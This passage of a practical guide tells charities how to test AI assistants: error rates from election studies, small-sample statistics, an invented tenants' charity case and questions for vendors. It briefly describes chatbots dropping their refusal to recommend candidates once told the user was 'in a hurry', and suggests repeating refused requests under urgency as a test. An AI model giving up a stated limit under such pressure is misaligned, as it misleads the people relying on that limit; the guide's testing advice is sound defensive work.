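Meta made a similar objection in 2024, after testers rated half of the answers from five AI models as inaccurate. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta said the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its public product, Meta AI, directed users to official sources in most of its answers to the same questions. The testers pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were using Llama 2.

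How much this objection matters depends on which product you plan to use. It matters somewhat for a voter who uses Claude's website, but less for a charity buying an assistant from a vendor that builds on the API, because the charity's clients might also lack the safeguards Anthropic mentioned.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Other groups that tested election answers published very different error rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. The research group Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of answers about Scotland's 2026 election, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*.

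| Test | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG | Wrong or outdated, on how to vote | 13.9% |
| ISD | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| ISD | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Demos | Any factual error | 34.1% |
| Forum AI | Any factual error | Almost 40% |

IFPG and ISD found similar rates of wrong or outdated answers, within two percentage points of each other. ISD's headline figure of 29% looks much higher than IFPG's 14% because it also includes answers that were correct but left out something useful, which made up 16% of all answers in ISD's test. The similarity may be partly luck, since the two groups used different questions and models.

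A charity should define what counts as an error before it sees any of the tool's answers. Otherwise, staff who like the tool may decide afterwards that its mistakes weren't serious. Three categories are enough for most purposes: a serious error, which could cause a client to lose money, a home or their health; an omission, which leaves out something the client needed; and a harmless slip.

### What thirty questions can show

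Staff can test a product on 30 enquiries in a few hours, in addition to the two hours for the procedure. They should choose the questions at random from last year's enquiries and remove names and other personal details. Questions they make up may be unusually easy or clearly worded. Someone who knows the subject should write down the correct answers before the test. Ideally, the person marking the product's answers should have had no part in choosing the product.

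| Serious errors in 30 answers | Rate in the test | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 7% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 6 | 20% | 36% |

The last column gives the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. A perfect result is less reassuring than it looks, because a tool that makes serious errors in 5% of its answers will still answer 30 questions without one about 21% of the time. To show that the true rate is probably below 5%, a charity would need about 60 questions with no serious errors.

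A test of thirty questions is much more likely to expose a very bad tool. A product that got a third of its answers wrong, as Claude did on IFPG's voting questions, would have only a 0.3% chance of making three or fewer errors.

But a test this small usually can't show which of two decent tools is better. If two products both make serious errors 10% of the time, their error counts on a 30-question test will differ by two or more about half the time. A charity that sees two errors from one product and four from another should choose on other grounds, such as privacy or price. ISD collected 400 answers from each model, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

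The same tool can also give different answers to the same question. During Hungary's 2026 election, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes gave materially different voting advice when researchers entered the same information again. Asking each question twice, in separate conversations, shows how consistent the tool is. Only the first answers should count towards the error rate, because repeating 30 questions doesn't provide the variety of 60 different ones.

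Testers should also repeat a request after the chatbot refuses it. All five chatbots NPR tested declined at first to recommend candidates, but four listed people to vote for after NPR wrote that the user was "in a hurry". If a vendor promises that its assistant won't tell clients whether to sign a contract, staff should ask it whether to sign one, then ask again and say they need an answer now.

The nonprofit can also note whether each answer links to an official source that clients can use to check it. In a study of nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections, the States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

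Finally, the charity can mark 30 old staff replies in the same way and compare the results with the tool's. Without this comparison, it might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than its own overworked advisers.

### A small charity chooses an assistant

Suppose a charity with five staff advises tenants and receives about 60 enquiries a week through its website. A vendor offers an AI assistant that would reply to clients directly. The basic plan uses Claude Sonnet 5 and a more expensive one uses Claude Fable 5.1. In its brochure, the vendor calls the assistant "safe" and mentions that independent evaluators have assessed Anthropic's models. The charity, the vendor and the test results are invented, but the documents are real.

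The charity's manager first turns "safe" into two claims. One is that at most one in 20 of the assistant's answers will contain a mistake that could make a client lose money or their home. The other is that the assistant will refer every client who mentions suicide to a staff member. The evaluators' reviews of sabotage and automated research cover neither claim, so the manager sets them aside.

In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs much like earlier models on user wellbeing. This is only a comparison, so the charity still doesn't know how often any of these models responds badly.

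The expensive plan isn't clearly safer. Anthropic reports mixed results for the model behind Fable 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, improved the results.

The most useful admission is Anthropic's June 2026 report that an older model, Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. But a vendor that builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so its clients don't automatically get this fix. The charity needs to ask the vendor what its system prompt says about suicide.

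The manager can't find an outside test of how well Claude answers tenancy questions. The closest substitute is IFPG's test on voting questions, which also depend on local rules and deadlines. She then fills in a score sheet, giving 2 for a good answer, 1 for a partly satisfactory one and 0 for a poor or unknown one.

| Question | Anthropic's system cards | IFPG's voting test | The charity's own test |
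|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address our claims? | 1: covers wellbeing but not tenancy | 1: similar questions on another subject | 2: our clients' real questions |
| What could the source see? | 2: the models and Anthropic's own website | 1: only the answers, partly through the API | 1: only the product's answers |
| What does it gain? | 0: sells the models | 1: alarming results attract attention | 1: staff hope to save time |
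| Who paid? | 0: Anthropic | 1: done for IFPG, whose donors we haven't checked | 1: the vendor gave us a free trial |
| Who controlled the text? | 0: Anthropic | 1: IFPG and its researchers, as far as we know | 2: we did |

The manager accepts a reassurance only from a source with no zeros, but she takes an admission against interest seriously from any source. Anthropic's statement about suicide therefore counts, even though its column contains three zeros. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because excellent access can't make up for a document that doesn't address the charity's claims.

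She records IFPG's dispute with Anthropic over the API as the disagreement. The vendor also uses the API, so Anthropic's objection gives her little reason to ignore IFPG's results.

The staff then test the basic plan on 30 old enquiries. They find four omissions and three serious errors, including a deadline that is a week too late. They also write five messages from imaginary clients in distress. The assistant offers to connect four of the clients to a staff member but gives the fifth only general advice about stress.

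The three errors don't prove that the assistant fails the charity's standard of one serious error in 20 answers, because a tool that met the standard would still make three or more errors in 19% of such tests. But they give the charity no reason to think that the assistant meets the standard either. At 60 enquiries a week, an error rate of 10% would mean about six serious mistakes a week, and the true number could be as high as 14. The charity also needed the assistant to pass on every client in distress, and its failure to pass on one is enough to reject the claim that it does.

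The charity decides not to let the assistant reply to clients. It will use the basic plan to draft replies for advisers to check, and any message that mentions suicide will go straight to a person. The bottom of the score sheet reads:

- **Disagreement:** IFPG and Anthropic, over whether API results represent Claude fairly. Our vendor uses the API.
- **Test:** Three serious errors in 30 answers. One failure in five messages from people in distress.
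- **Decision:** Drafts only, checked by an adviser.
- **Would change our mind:** No serious errors in 60 new questions, and no missed messages in a larger test of distress.
- **Look again:** In three months, or when the vendor changes the model. The manager is responsible.

Checking the drafts won't catch everything. If the assistant makes six serious errors a week and advisers notice five, one will still reach a client. During the first month, the manager could add a few deliberate mistakes to the drafts, see how many the advisers find, and remove any they miss before anyone sends a reply.

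If the charity only wanted the assistant to tell people its opening hours, it could have reached a different decision with the same evidence, because a mistake would do little harm. But it might not need AI for that, since a clear page of common questions might be enough. In *Key questions to ask*, a guide for public bodies that buy AI, the Open Contracting Partnership asks whether a simpler system based on fixed rules would work as well.

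### Questions for the vendor

A charity often buys from a vendor that didn't build the underlying model, and only the vendor knows what it has added. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) shows how one large nonprofit deals with this. The American Civil Liberties Union uses it only for products whose generative AI features it can't switch off, so a good first question is whether you can switch them off. A small charity probably doesn't need all nine pages. These questions, several of them adapted from the ACLU and the Open Contracting Partnership, cover most of what it needs to know:

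1. Which model and version does the product use, and will you tell us before you change it?
2. What instructions and filters have you added, and how do they deal with suicide and self-harm?
3. What evidence do you have about how often the product is wrong or makes things up?
4. Who produced that evidence, and do they have financial ties to you or the model's developer?
5. When did they test the product, and what did you change as a result?
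6. How long do you keep our clients' messages, and which of your employees can read them?
7. Will you promise in the contract not to train AI on our data without our consent?
8. If the product gives a client a harmful answer, who deals with it and how quickly?
9. Can we export our records if we leave?

The vendor's answers are self-reports too, so it matters whether anyone could check them. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) gives an example of a weak answer, in which the vendor says it logs conversations to improve the service and protects privacy under its standard policy, and a strong one, in which it says it keeps all prompts and outputs for 30 days and then permanently deletes them. The strong answer could still be false, but giving it is riskier for the vendor, particularly if the charity puts it in the contract.

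A refusal to answer isn't always suspicious, because a small vendor may not know how Anthropic trained its model. But the vendor should know which model it uses, what instructions it has written and how long it keeps messages. If it can't answer those questions, the charity should look for another vendor.

### Free guidance

A charity can base its policy on existing guidance. NTEN offers a free list called *Questions to ask Generative AI Vendors*, and its online hub has resources on AI for nonprofits. The Open Contracting Partnership's questions are also free, though many suit a government department building its own system better than a charity buying a finished product. Its most useful advice for a small charity is to decide in advance what level of performance would be "good enough" and what to do when the tool falls short. It also recommends consulting people who represent the tool's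 eventual users, which for a tenants' charity could mean a few former clients.

In England and Wales, trustees can start with the Charity Commission's *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short introduction whose main message is to use AI responsibly and in a way that furthers the charity's purposes. It won't help trustees choose a product. The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* is more specific. According to *New guidance for charities using AI in fundraising* (2026), it also applies when a charity doesn't use AI itself but hires a company that does, which trustees could easily overlook.

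AI companies also give nonprofits free tools and staff time. These gifts can be valuable, but a charity that depends on one may become reluctant to look for its faults. The Stanford Social Innovation Review has published a call for common standards on such gifts, to be drawn up with help from nonprofits and the communities they serve. Until those standards exist, a charity can ask the same four questions about its own position. If the vendor supplies the tool, trains the staff and helps write the evaluation, a funder shouldn't give much weight to the charity's favourable verdict.

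### When to pay for an expert, or share one

A charity should pay for expert help if a mistake could seriously hurt someone before staff notice it. It should also do so if the tool can access client records or act on its own, for example by sending emails or changing appointments. A test of 30 questions can't show whether an attacker could trick the assistant into revealing someone's file. Testing for that takes different skills from checking tenancy advice, and the charity's advisers probably don't have them.

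An expert is more useful once the charity has decided what it needs to know. A consultant could spend weeks on the question "Is this AI safe?" but can investigate "Can one client get this assistant to reveal another client's messages?" in a few days.

Charities with similar clients can share the cost. If an expert needs three days at $800 a day to examine a product that six charities are considering, the $2,400 bill comes to $400 each. The charities could also share their test results. If each tried 30 different questions and found no serious errors, the combined 180 answers would suggest a serious error rate below about 2%, compared with 10% for one charity alone. Combining results works only if all six test the same version with the same settings, and a charity whose clients ask unusual questions should still look at its own results.

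The four questions also apply to the expert. A consultant who earns a commission from the vendor or installs its products has a reason to recommend those products. The charities should pay the consultant themselves, agree in advance that they will receive the full report, and ask what the consultant wasn't able to check.
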